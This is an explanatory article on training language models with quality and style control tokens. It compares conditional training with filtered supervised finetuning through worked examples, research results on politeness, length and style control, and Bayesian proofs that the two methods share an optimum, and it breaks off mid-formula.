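# Control tokens in text generation, and how training on labelled feedback differs from finetuning on filtered examples

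## Language models, finetuning and the two ways to use a quality label

A control token is a label that a developer adds to a language model's training text and that a user supplies later to request text of the same kind. Early control tokens named a style, length or topic, but a label can also name a quality, with "good" placed before answers that people liked and "bad" before the rest. Ordinary training on all the labelled texts is called conditional training. The main alternative is filtered supervised finetuning, a simpler method that discards the bad answers and trains on the good ones without labels. Both methods start from the same ratings and use the same loss function, which raises the question of whether they produce the same model.

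### Next-token prediction

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Multiply these predictions along a text and you have the probability of the whole text. Training adjusts the network's weights, $\theta$, to make the training texts as probable as possible. In symbols it lowers the loss that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, writes as

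$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of training texts and $x_{<t}$ is everything that comes before token $t$. Each token costs the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A token to which the model gave one chance in two costs 0.69, and a token to which it gave one in a hundred costs 4.6.

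Quality labels exist because this formula doesn't account for whether a text is true, polite or well written. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, so if seven in ten answers to a question are wrong, a perfectly trained model will answer it wrongly seven times in ten.

Pretraining is the long initial run of next-token prediction, mostly on text from the web. It yields a base model, which continues text and doesn't reliably do anything else. Given "What is the capital of France?", a base model might go on with "What is the capital of Germany?", in Lambert's example, since a list of questions is a perfectly likely thing for that sentence to begin. Supervised finetuning (SFT) deals with this. The developer collects prompts together with responses worth copying and carries on training. With $x_i$ for a prompt and $y_i$ for its response, the loss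 is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Supervised finetuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining, but leaves out the prompt's tokens so that the model learns to write answers and not user questions. After SFT, a model asked for the capital of France replies that it is Paris. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, is also lower than in pretraining. For OLMo 2, an open model, it peaked at $3 \times 10^{-4}$ in pretraining and at $1 \times 10^{-5}$ in SFT. The number of examples varies a lot. Lambert puts it at about ten thousand for OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022 and about a million for Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024.

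### Where the labels come from

SFT needs a judge, most obviously a person, to decide which responses are worth copying. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback for text generation, treats feedback as a function that takes an input and one or more outputs and returns a verdict, which in the simplest case is 0 for bad or 1 for good. The survey also covers star ratings, rankings and written comments. People find it hard to reduce a complicated text to a single score, and they disagree with each other's scores. Ranking a few alternatives tends to be easier. Human feedback of every kind costs money, which is why machines produce most large-scale labels.

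Some of these machines are simple rule-checking programs. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) scored Python code by counting its breaches of the language's style guide with pycodestyle, an off-the-shelf program. To score text for insults and threats, it used a classifier, a model trained to estimate the probability that a comment is toxic. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), on a model that reasons before it answers, describes removing low-scoring examples with a mix of checks: code has to compile, reasoning problems have to end in an answer that a program can verify, and another language model scores everything else for helpfulness and safety.

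A reward model is the more general device. It is a model that scores a text for how well it meets a preference, and developers usually train it on pairs of answers in which a person has picked the better one. If $r(x, y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the standard version sets

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

and adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. A lead of one point means that a judge should prefer the first answer about 73% of the time. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing, and the scale has no natural point at which "bad" turns into "good". Somebody has to pick a threshold. When Korbak and colleagues filtered documents, they set theirs at a chosen percentile of the scores in the training data, which makes "good"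 a statement about rank within a particular pile of text.

### Ten answers to one question

Suppose a model has written ten answers to the question "Why does ice float on water?" Three explain that water expands as it freezes, which makes ice less dense than the liquid. Four say trapped air bubbles make it float. Two only ask more questions about ice. The last explains the expansion correctly but adds the false claim that all liquids expand when they freeze. A rater marks the three correct answers good and the other seven bad.

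The model's base distribution is the probability of it producing each possible answer, before anyone has rated them. If the ten answers are a fair sample, the model currently gives a good answer 30% of the time. SFT on all ten without labels would leave that rate unchanged.

Filtered SFT deletes seven answers and trains on three:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{filtered}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{good}} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

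If training goes perfectly, each of the three good answers ends up with a probability of one third and the air bubbles are gone.

This is common practice, and ten is a realistic number. In the usual form, which Lambert calls rejection sampling, the model writes a batch of answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the top scorers are used for SFT. Successful versions have used 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt. DeepSeek built a set of roughly 800,000 examples this way for its R1 model. More recently, *OffSeeker* (2026) used filtering to train an agent that researches questions on the web. It had proprietary models work through the questions, then discarded runs with tool errors, broken formatting, wrong answers or poor overall quality, which left 33,000 runs for ordinary SFT.

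Filtering can also change which questions the model is trained on. Lambert gives an example with five questions and four scored answers to each. Keeping the best answer to each question retains all five questions, but keeping the five best answers overall takes two answers to one question and none to another, whose best answer scored only 0.6. Using one score cutoff for all answers therefore tends to remove the questions the model answers poorly, as well as its bad answers.

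Conditional training deletes nothing. It writes "good" in front of three answers and "bad" in front of seven, and trains on all ten. With $f_i$ for the label on answer $i$, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cond}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{10} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid f_i, x)$$

To get a good answer, the developer puts "good" after the question and lets the model continue. A perfectly trained model would give each of the three good answers a probability of one third after "good", and each of the seven bad answers a probability of one seventh after "bad". The procedure is called conditional SFT when it is used to finetune an existing model.

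Implementations differ in where they place the labels and whether the loss includes them. Korbak and colleagues put a label before every sentence, or every line of code, because they found this worked substantially better than one label per document. They also include the labels in the loss, so their models learn to predict the labels as well as the text. In the formula above, which is also used in *Bridging the Gap*, the label is given and the loss covers only the answer.

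Filtered SFT and conditional training both use a fixed set of texts and only raise the probability of those texts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model instead writes new answers throughout training, a reward model scores them, and each update makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely.

### What the seven bad answers could be worth

On the ice question, the conditional model should respond to the "good" label with the same three answers as the filtered model, in the same proportions. Under ideal conditions, one can prove that this holds generally. But in a network, the same weights produce both good and bad answers, so every update on an air-bubble answer also changes weights that the correct answers use. Whether the two procedures give the same model in practice depends on what those extra updates do. If they have an effect, we also need to find out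 whether it is desirable.

The argument for deleting bad answers is that nobody wants the model to produce them, so it may as well train only on good ones. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning (and can be improved)* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) gives theoretical support for this when reward is sparse, for instance 1 for success and 0 for anything else. In that setting, SFT on the successes maximizes a lower bound on the expected reward, the quantity that reinforcement learning tries to maximize. Failed answers earn zero, so they add nothing to the expected reward. The paper also proposes weighting the examples unequally, which tightens the bound. Plain filtered SFT can therefore be improved even without using the discarded answers.

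Deleting the bad answers is also safe. A method that gives them a negative weight, pushing their probability down, can improve its objective indefinitely, because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. This may ruin the model. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) argues for dropping negative examples because the objective then has an upper bound and training is stable. This is a good argument against negative weights, but it doesn't apply to conditional training, which never pushes an answer's probability down. The seven bad answers enter the conditional loss with the same positive sign as the three good ones, only in a different context.

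Another argument for training only on the good answers is that finetuning teaches a model very little. *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment*, which Lambert discusses, proposed that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that finetuning only selects the format for presenting it. If so, a small set of good examples is enough to show the format, and training on seven examples of the wrong format wastes computing time. Lambert thinks the hypothesis is wrong in general. He grants that a few thousand examples can change how a model chats, but says the gains don't always carry over to harder abilities, and that training on mathematics problems improves scores across a range of reasoning tests. If he is right, the bad answers could matter, but his objection doesn't show that they do.

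*Bridging the Gap* lists a drawback of training only on approved outputs, which is that the rejected ones "may contain useful information". The tenth answer about ice is mostly a correct explanation, but the filter deletes all of it because of one false sentence. Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), in *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, add that a model trained only on positively rated text may be worse at recognizing and correcting errors, because it has never seen one marked as such. The three good answers never mention air bubbles, so the model can't learn from them that air bubbles are a mistake. A model trained with labels can learn what distinguishes good answers from bad ones, and could in principle apply that to questions for which it has no good example, such as the hard question that was left out of Lambert's selection.

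Conditional training also carries a risk, because it helps only if the network learns to use the label. Until then, it is equivalent to SFT on all ten answers, and the model gives a good answer three times in ten. A short finetuning run on few examples might never get far past that point. Filtered SFT avoids this risk because it trains only on the good answers.

How much a model loses when a text is deleted also depends on who wrote the text. In the ice example, the model wrote all ten answers itself, so their content about hydrogen bonds or air bubbles was already in its weights in some form, and the new information is mainly the rater's verdict. In pretraining, a web page with an insult in its third paragraph may contain facts that appear nowhere else in the training data. Korbak and colleagues argue that such text should be kept because strict filtering of pretraining data damages a model's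 abilities and good data is already scarce. They want the model to learn from the undesirable text, and they use the label to keep it from imitating that text when it generates.

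## How control tokens for style, length and content are trained

Developers used labels for attributes that a program can measure directly from a text, such as which pronoun it contains or how many characters it has, before they used them for quality. The procedure has stayed much the same across these uses. A program computes an attribute of every output in the training data. If the attribute is a number, the program divides the values into a few ranges, called buckets, and gives each one a label. The model is then trained on the labelled outputs using ordinary conditional training.

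Nothing in the training loss rewards obeying the label. The network comes to use it because the label gives away a fact about the output before the output starts. Write $X$ for the input, $Y$ for the output and $F$ for the label. Without the label, the lowest average loss that any model can reach is the entropy $H(Y \mid X)$, which measures how uncertain the output remains for someone who has seen only the input. With the label it is $H(Y \mid X, F)$. Since the input and output together fix the label,

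$$H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, F) = H(F \mid X)$$

A label can reduce the loss by at most the uncertainty about which label applies. If the input already determines the label, the label cannot reduce the loss, so training does not push the network to use it. A label that splits the outputs evenly in two can reduce the loss by up to 0.69 nats per output, however long the output is.

### Politeness in translation

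German has a familiar word for "you" (*du*) and a polite one (*Sie*), and an English sentence often doesn't show which one the translation needs. Translation programs built on hand-written rules offered a politeness setting as early as the 1990s. In *Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016) added one to a neural system, which learns from pairs of English and German sentences instead of using rules.

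Their labels come from the German half of each pair. A parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, finds the verbs and pronouns. A sentence with a polite pronoun counts as polite, one with a familiar pronoun or an imperative verb counts as informal, and one with none of these counts as neutral. A sentence that matches both classes counts as informal, because the least reliable rule is the one that treats *Sie* at the start of a sentence as polite. In that position the word for "they" is capitalised too, so the two look the same. Out of 5.58 million pairs of film subtitles, the rules marked 1.09 million as informal and 0.48 million as polite.

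The label then goes at the end of the English sentence as an extra word, which requires no change to the network. The system's attention mechanism reweights all the source words for each target word, so the label is still available when a pronoun comes late in the translation.

In each pass through the data, only a random half of the polite and informal sentences carried their label, so that the system would still work without one. Neutral sentences got a random label half the time. Otherwise, labels would have appeared only on sentences that address somebody, and the system might have learned to insert a pronoun whenever there was a label.

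On 2,000 test sentences with "you" in the English, the system wrote 351 polite translations and 1,471 informal ones when given no label. With the polite label it wrote 1,728 polite and 64 informal translations, and with the informal label it wrote 28 polite and 1,831 informal. On a random sample of 2,000 sentences, most of which address nobody, it wrote 1,385 neutral translations without a label, 1,386 with the polite label and 1,365 with the informal one, so the labels caused few unwanted pronouns.

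The label is a soft constraint, though. The model translated "You foolish boy" with the informal *du* under either label. Hardly anyone says that politely, so in the training data the English words alone would have been enough to predict *du*, and the label would have added little information.

Sennrich and colleagues also measured BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation. The score was 20.7 without labels and 23.9 when each sentence carried the label of its human translation. Those labels gave the system information about the human translations, so the higher score doesn't mean it had become better at translating. Labelling every sentence as polite lowered the score to 17.9, because more than half of the human translations were informal.

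### Output length

Length is even easier to label, because it can be measured directly from any text. In *Controlling Output Length in Neural Encoder-Decoders*, Kikuchi, Neubig and colleagues (2016) trained a network to write a headline from the first sentence of a news article, using about 3.6 million sentence-headline pairs. The label was the headline's length in bytes, which for English is close to the number of characters.

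They tried two places for it. The first method keeps a table of 300 embeddings, one for each number of bytes still to go. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a symbol inside a network, and training adjusts it along with the other weights. The count starts at the requested length and goes down with each word:

$$l_1 = \text{requested length}, \qquad l_{t+1} = \max\bigl(0,\; l_t - \text{bytes}(y_t)\bigr)$$

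At every step the network receives the embedding for $l_t$, the space remaining. The second method supplies the length only once. It multiplies a single learned vector by the requested number of bytes and puts the result into the network's memory before the first word. The network was an LSTM, which reads and writes one word at a time and carries a memory forward between words, so in principle it could learn to subtract each word's length itself. This method needs no buckets, since all lengths use the same vector.

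For comparison, Kikuchi and colleagues took an ordinary headline network and changed only how it generated headlines. One version couldn't end the headline until it reached the requested length. The other discarded any candidate whose length fell outside a permitted range.

The labels controlled length. These systems generate text by beam search, which builds several candidate outputs in parallel and keeps the most probable. When the target was a 30-byte headline about bird flu, the network with the target length in its memory produced candidates of 28 to 32 bytes, while the ordinary network's candidates ranged from 32 to 57.

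The gain in quality was smaller. On ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with human-written summaries, the countdown method scored 26.73 at a limit of 75 bytes, against 25.87 and 26.01 for the two methods that changed only generation. At 50 bytes, the labelled networks scored 20.78 and 20.87, against 20.00 and 20.08. At 30 bytes, there was no significant difference. Kikuchi and colleagues suspect that there were too few training examples this short. Training headlines averaged 30% of the source sentence's length, while the 30-byte limit required about 15%.

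### Several labels at once

A developer can attach more than one label to the same text. Ficler and Goldberg (2017) did this with film reviews in *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation*. The *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) lists their two content attributes, sentiment and theme, and four style attributes: length and whether the text is descriptive, has a personal voice and sounds professional. Each value of each attribute had its own embedding, and the network, again an LSTM, received the embeddings for all of a text's labels at every step.

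They compared models by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better. The labelled model did better than an unlabelled one trained on all the reviews, unsurprisingly, since six labels reveal a lot about a sentence. It also did better than unlabelled models trained on subsets of the reviews, which is close to a comparison between conditional training and filtering. However, this result is weak evidence about bad answers, because a review in the wrong style is still competent English, and some of the advantage may again come from the information in the labels.

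*Controllable Abstractive Summarization* (Fan, Grangier and Auli, 2017) puts labels in front of news articles to control the summary's length, the outlet whose style it imitates (CNN or the Daily Mail) and the people or places it should mention. The average length of the summaries followed the ten length labels. Length control also improved the ROUGE score the most, while outlet style added only 0.2 points. Fan et al. attribute the gain from length control to summary length being so uncertain that even people can't predict it well, which fits the entropy argument.

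Requests to include a particular name in the summary worked less well. The summary included the name 61% of the time when it came from the article's first three sentences, but only 34% of the time when it could come from anywhere in the article. The difficult cases were minor names far from the beginning. Human summaries seldom mention these, so the training data contained few examples of them, as it did of very short headlines.

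### Labels against weighted decoding in conversation

*What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) is the most thorough of these early tests. See and colleagues trained a chatbot on PersonaChat, about 9,000 conversations in which two strangers, each with a short invented biography, get to know each other. The chatbot repeated itself, gave bland replies, ignored what the other person had said, and asked too many or too few questions. The researchers tried to control all four faults with conditional training and a rival method, then asked people which settings they liked.

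For conditional training, a program labels every reply. Specificity shows how the buckets work. If $R$ is the number of replies in the data and $c_w$ the number that contain the word $w$, then

$$\text{IDF}(w) = \log\frac{R}{c_w}$$

is high for rare words. The program rescales this to run from 0 to 1, averages it over the words of a reply, and sorts the replies into ten buckets of equal size. Each bucket has an embedding of ten numbers. The network receives the embedding at every step of writing the reply, which worked better than putting the label at the end of the input or at the start of the reply. Training starts from the finished chatbot and continues with the usual loss, so this is finetuning.

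To control how often a chatbot asks questions, See and colleagues used eleven buckets, numbered 0 to 10, instead of a "question" or "no question" label. They filled the buckets with training examples at random, but in proportions such that bucket 3, for instance, contained 30% questions. They wanted one setting for a whole conversation, whereas a binary label would have forced the user to decide before every reply whether the chatbot should ask something. The bucket number sets the rate of questions, and the network uses the conversation to determine when to ask them.

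The rival method, weighted decoding, leaves training alone and changes the scores of words during generation. At each step, every word $w$ that could come next gets the score

$$\text{score}(w) = \text{score so far} + \log P(w \mid \text{context}) + \sum_i \lambda_i\, f_i(w)$$

Here $f_i(w)$ measures some feature of the word, such as its rarity, and $\lambda_i$ is a weight that the user sets. A positive weight makes words with that feature more likely, and a negative weight makes them less likely. The user can make the weight as large as they like, but the feature must be a property of single words.

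| Attribute | How the program measures it | Conditional training | Weighted decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Overlap with earlier replies | Failed | Worked |
| Specificity | Average rarity of the words | Worked over a narrow range | Wide range, with nonsense at the extremes |
| Relatedness | Similarity in meaning to the other person's last remark | Almost no effect | Worked, with nonsense at high weights |
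| Questions | A question mark in the reply | 1.4% to 97.7% questions | Partly worked, with side effects |

Conditional training failed on repetition because the human-written training conversations contained too few repetitive replies to learn from. Its failure on relatedness can't be explained by too small a potential gain in training loss, since a label with ten equally full buckets can reduce the loss by up to 2.3 nats per reply, more than three times as much as a two-way label can. See and colleagues conclude that their network could learn simple properties of the reply, such as whether it has a question mark, but not a relation between the reply and the input.

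Weighted decoding had the opposite weakness. When someone said they were studying law, a strong preference for common words produced just "Oh", and a strong preference for rare ones produced a string of words from several languages. Weighted decoding encouraged questions by favouring words like "how" and "what", so a high weight could produce rows of question marks, and a negative weight discouraged harmless statements containing those words, such as one about learning how to knit. The two methods also interfered with each other. With the highest question label, 97.7% of replies were questions, but this fell to 79.7% when weighted decoding penalized repeated word pairs, because many questions contain "do you" or "what is". Applying that penalty only after beam search, to rank the finished candidates, raised the rate to 99.5%.

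More than 100 crowdworkers then rated each of 28 versions after a short chat, scoring how much they enjoyed the conversation from 1 to 4. After adjustment for how strict each rater was, the uncontrolled chatbot scored 2.29, the chatbot with repetition control 2.82, the one with a question label added as well 2.99, and human partners 3.04. With the best question setting, the chatbot asked questions in 65.7% of its replies, compared with 28.8% for people in the training data. See and colleagues point out that this version matched the winner of a recent chatbot competition, which was trained on about twelve times as much data.

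The question label contributed only a small part of the improvement over the uncontrolled chatbot. Three quarters came from repetition control, which was done with weighted decoding. A version with stricter repetition control and no question label scored 2.97, practically the same as the best labelled version. Controlling relatedness had looked promising when the researchers read samples, but it didn't raise ratings at any setting.

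The two methods can be compared directly on specificity, because each had a version that used words of about the same rarity. Raters read pairs of conversations and picked the more interesting speaker. The weighted decoding version beat the repetition-controlled chatbot 75.5% of the time, and the conditional training version beat it 56.2% of the time. Their scores for fluency and making sense were nearly identical. At moderate settings, then, weighted decoding did better with raters, and the safety of conditional training mattered only at extreme settings.

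*Style Control for Schema-Guided Natural Language Generation* (Tsai, Oraby and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison on messages from booking and search assistants, using GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had pretrained on web text. Each label was a new token in the vocabulary, placed right after the marker that opens the text. Some labels came from simple counts, such as "short" for a message of seven tokens or fewer and "long" for one of fifteen or more. Others, such as formality and empathy, came from classifiers. Conditional training worked best for styles that depend on particular words, such as the use of "I" or "you", but a form of weighted decoding guided by the classifiers was more accurate for styles that depend on meaning. Conditional training therefore still had the weakness that See and colleagues found, even with a pretrained network.

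### Simplification, and labels that overlap

A label can also describe how an output differs from its input. In *Controllable Sentence Simplification*, Martin and colleagues (2019) trained a model on about 296,000 sentences from English Wikipedia, each paired with a counterpart from the Simple English edition. For each pair, they computed four ratios between the two sentences: length in characters, similarity of spelling, rarity of words and depth of grammatical structure. They grouped the ratios into buckets 0.05 wide, capped at 2, which gives 40 labels per attribute. If the simple sentence has 22 characters and the original 71, the length label is 0.3. They placed the labels in front of the original sentence as ordinary tokens.

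The length label worked almost exactly as intended. The other three, each trained alone, mostly made sentences shorter. Deleting words also makes a sentence less similar to the original, removes rare words and simplifies its grammar, so shortening tended to accompany all three labels, and the network learned that association. (A label can also correlate with features of the prompt.) Martin and colleagues dealt with this by training each of the three together with the length label and then holding length at 1.0. With the word-rarity label, the network then replaced "designated as" with "called", and with the grammar label it split long sentences in two.

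Labels also raised the overall score, SARI, which compares the words that a system adds, keeps and deletes with what human simplifiers did. On the validation data, the network scored 37.06 without labels and 41.1 with the labels for word rarity and similarity. Adding the other two labels did not raise the score significantly further. The best version scored 41.87 on the test set, compared with 40.45 for the best earlier system.

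Part of this gain comes from choosing the settings well. The training pairs vary widely in how much shorter the simple sentence is, but the human simplifications used for validation and testing average 93% of the original length. Martin and colleagues tried different ratios on the validation data and found that a length ratio of 0.95 worked best. Deleting every training pair with a different ratio could also have matched that target, but producing shorter sentences would then have required another model.

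Extreme requests failed here as well. With length held at 1.0 and similarity at 0.25, the model turned a sentence about a dark asteroid into a garbled note on the naming of a moon, ending in a long run of initials.

### CTRL and labels from the structure of the web

All of these systems used labels for one narrow task, but *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) used them in pretraining. CTRL has 1.63 billion parameters, and the paper presents it as the largest publicly released language model at the time. It learned from 140 GB of text, including Wikipedia, old books, news, Amazon reviews and posts from 45 sections of Reddit.

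Keskar and colleagues labelled each text by its source, so they didn't have to write rules or train a classifier to produce the labels. They split the data into pieces of 256 or 512 tokens and put a code for the source at the start of each piece.

CTRL is a transformer, a network that can directly use all earlier tokens when it processes each new one. A label at the start therefore stays available throughout the text and doesn't have to be repeated at every step, as it did for See and colleagues' LSTM.

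More codes could follow the first, such as the star rating for a review or the address for many web pages. Given the opening words "A knife", the code for horror stories produced a scene with a scream and a spider, while the code for reviews produced a satisfied customer's four-star review. Invented web addresses also worked. When one described a US president meeting a British prime minister, changing its date from 2007 to 2014 to 2018 produced articles on Bush and Blair, Obama and Cameron, and Trump and May. Codes also worked in some new combinations. For example, the code for a politics forum, followed by the start of a French sentence, produced a post in French, although Keskar and colleagues had found no such posts in the training data.

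These are selected examples. Unlike the work on politeness, *CTRL* doesn't report how often the text matches its code, so we can't tell how reliable the control was. The star rating is close to a quality label, but it measures how much the customer liked the product rather than how good the review is.

A model trained this way can also run backwards, to estimate which source a given text resembles most. Put each code in turn in front of the text and add up the loss over its tokens, which gives $p(x \mid c)$, the probability of the text $x$ under the code $c$. Bayes' rule then turns these into probabilities for the codes:

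$$p(c \mid x) \propto p(x \mid c)\, p(c)$$

Suppose a paragraph has a total loss of 40.0 after the code for books and 42.3 after the code for reviews. The difference of 2.3 makes the paragraph about ten times as probable under the code for books. The term $p(c)$ is the probability of each source before considering the text. If $p(c)$ were each source's share of the training data, and there were ten times as much review text as book text, the two factors would cancel and both sources would be about equally likely. Keskar and colleagues found that using these shares favoured large sources too heavily, so they gave every source the same $p(c)$.

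The results are often sensible. The model attributed a sentence about a landlord suing over unpaid rent to a legal advice forum, and the opening of a Shakespeare sonnet to Project Gutenberg, a library of old books. But a small change in punctuation can change the results. For the claim that global warming is a lie, the top three sources included a forum for conspiracy theories when the sentence ended in a full stop, and a forum for simple explanations when it didn't. A forum about science appeared in both lists and in the lists for the opposite claim. Keskar and colleagues warn against reading the ranking as a measure of truth, since people argue about a claim in the same places they make it.

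## When conditioning and filtering give the same model

Filtered SFT and conditional training have the same optimum. Given unlimited data and a network that can represent any distribution, a model trained on only the good responses would match a model trained on all of them and then asked for "good". This holds when answers are plainly good or bad, as in the ice question, and also when raters disagree. The proof needs little more than Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives the result for feedback written in words, of which a one-word label is the simplest case. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), describes conditional training in pretraining the same way.

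### Bayes' rule applied to a rating

Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the base distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. Let $p(\text{good} \mid x, y)$ be the chance that a rater marks this response good. The model writes $y$ and the rater approves of it with a probability equal to the product of the two. Dividing by the total probability of a good rating gives

$$p(y \mid x, \text{good}) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\; p(\text{good} \mid x, y)}{p(\text{good} \mid x)}, \qquad p(\text{good} \mid x) = \sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)\; p(\text{good} \mid x, y')$$

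The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution of responses that got a good rating. The denominator is the same for every response, so it only makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The model writes A half the time, but raters seldom like it. C is the rarest response and the one they like most.

| Response | Base probability | Chance of "good" | Product | Probability given "good" | Probability given "bad" |
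|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.03 |

The products add up to 0.38, so 38% of the model's responses currently get a good rating. A model that followed the "given good" column would get a good rating 64% of the time, since $0.13 \times 0.1 + 0.39 \times 0.5 + 0.47 \times 0.9 \approx 0.64$.

### Why both methods aim at this distribution

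If we draw 10,000 responses from the base model and have each one rated once, the responses rated good include, on average, 500 copies of A, 1,500 of B and 1,800 of C. Filtered SFT trains on these 3,800 responses, which already have the proportions 0.13, 0.39 and 0.47.

To see that training copies these proportions, we need the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

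$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p_\theta(y)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If $q$ is the distribution of the kept responses, the average loss of filtered SFT is

$$-\sum_y q(y) \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = H(q) + \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

The entropy $H(q)$ depends only on the data, so training can reduce only the KL term, which is smallest when $p_\theta = q$.

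If several raters judge each response, a developer can also reach this optimum by keeping every response and multiplying its loss by its share of good votes. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* describes SFT with positive rewards as fitting a target proportional to the data probability times the reward. Here the reward is the share of good votes, so the target is again in the ratio 0.05 to 0.15 to 0.18.

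Conditional training uses all 10,000 responses, 3,800 of them after the label "good" and 6,200 after "bad". Its average loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cond}} = 0.38\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{good}} + 0.62\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{bad}}$$

where each term is the average loss on the responses with that label. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{good}}$ is the filtered SFT loss with one extra word in the prompt. If the network can fit any distribution after each label, whatever it learns to do after "bad" leaves $\mathcal{L}_{\text{good}}$ untouched. Training can then minimise the two terms separately, and after "good" the model ends up with the same posterior as the filtered model.

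The weights 0.38 and 0.62 don't affect the optimum. Luo and colleagues point out that any other mix of feedback would have the same solution for the kinds of feedback it contains. A developer could therefore duplicate good examples until they made up half the data without changing the optimum. Filtered SFT is the extreme case, in which all the examples are good and the model learns nothing about "bad". Any difference between the two methods has to come from $\mathcal{L}_{\text{bad}}$, through parameters that both labels use.

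### How a rating of the whole response affects each word

A rating applies to a finished response, so, as Luo and colleagues note, it can't guide generation token by token. A conditional model has to anticipate it, and Bayes' rule gives the probabilities it should learn:

$$p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, \text{good}) = p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \times \frac{p(\text{good} \mid x, y_{\le t})}{p(\text{good} \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

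The label makes a token more likely if writing it improves the finished response's chance of a good rating. Suppose responses A and B both begin with "Because" and C begins with "Water". Responses that begin with "Because" get a good rating 25% of the time, compared with 38% for all responses, so the label reduces the probability of "Because" from 0.8 to 0.53. If the model does write "Because", the label raises the probability of continuing with B from 0.375 to 0.75.

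The filtered model learns the same next-token probabilities without a label, because they are simply the frequencies in the good pile.

### Why the model still writes bad responses

A model that always wrote C would get a good rating 90% of the time, so the 64% from conditioning or filtering is well below the best possible. Both methods still produce the bad response A because the original model wrote it often and raters occasionally approve of it. Conditioning on "good" samples a typical response from those rated good, rather than choosing the response most likely to be rated good.

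The improvement depends on how much the responses differ in quality. If $m$ is the original share of good ratings and $v$ is the variance of the chances across the model's responses, the new share is

$$m + \frac{v}{m}$$

Here $v$ is about 0.098, which gives $0.38 + 0.098/0.38 \approx 0.64$. If raters were equally likely to approve of every response, $v$ would be zero and neither method would improve anything.

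At the other extreme, each response always gets the same verdict, as when a program checks the answer to a maths problem. The share of good responses then rises to 100%. Luo and colleagues prove that in this case the posterior also maximises the expected share of correct responses. A model that wrote the same correct response every time would score just as well, but the posterior keeps the correct responses in their original proportions.

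### The same optimum in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can reach this distribution too, if the reward is $\log p(\text{good} \mid x, y)$ and the model pays a penalty for moving away from the base distribution. The objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\bigl[\log p(\text{good} \mid x, y)\bigr] - \text{KL}\bigl(p_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, p(y \mid x)\bigr)$$

Write out the KL divergence and combine the logarithms. By Bayes' rule, $p(y \mid x)\,p(\text{good} \mid x, y)$ equals $p(\text{good} \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, \text{good})$, so the objective becomes

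$$\log p(\text{good} \mid x) - \text{KL}\bigl(p_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, p(y \mid x, \text{good})\bigr)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the trained model. The second is zero when the model equals the posterior and negative otherwise, so the posterior is the unique optimum. The three responses show the trade-off:

| Model | Expected log chance of "good" | KL from base | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
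| Unchanged base model | −1.38 | 0 | −1.38 |
| Always C | −0.11 | 1.61 | −1.71 |
| Posterior | −0.63 | 0.34 | −0.97 |

Always writing C gets the best reward but is so far from the base model that it scores worse than not training at all.

Without the penalty, "always C" would score highest. Korbak calls this distribution collapse and argues that even a perfect reward function doesn't prevent it, because maximising reward doesn't reward variety. A model that could write many acceptable responses would still put all its probability on the best one. He cites work on translation, summarisation and dialogue, among other tasks, in which reward maximisation made text less fluent and less varied. In his view, the KL penalty turns the problem into Bayesian inference, with the base model as the prior and the reward as evidence. This argument first appeared in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed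 as Bayesian inference* (2022). *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) calls the equivalence a known result and includes a short proof "for completeness".

RLHF usually takes its reward $r(x, y)$ from a reward model and multiplies the penalty by a coefficient $\beta$. The optimum is then

$$\frac{1}{Z}\; p(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

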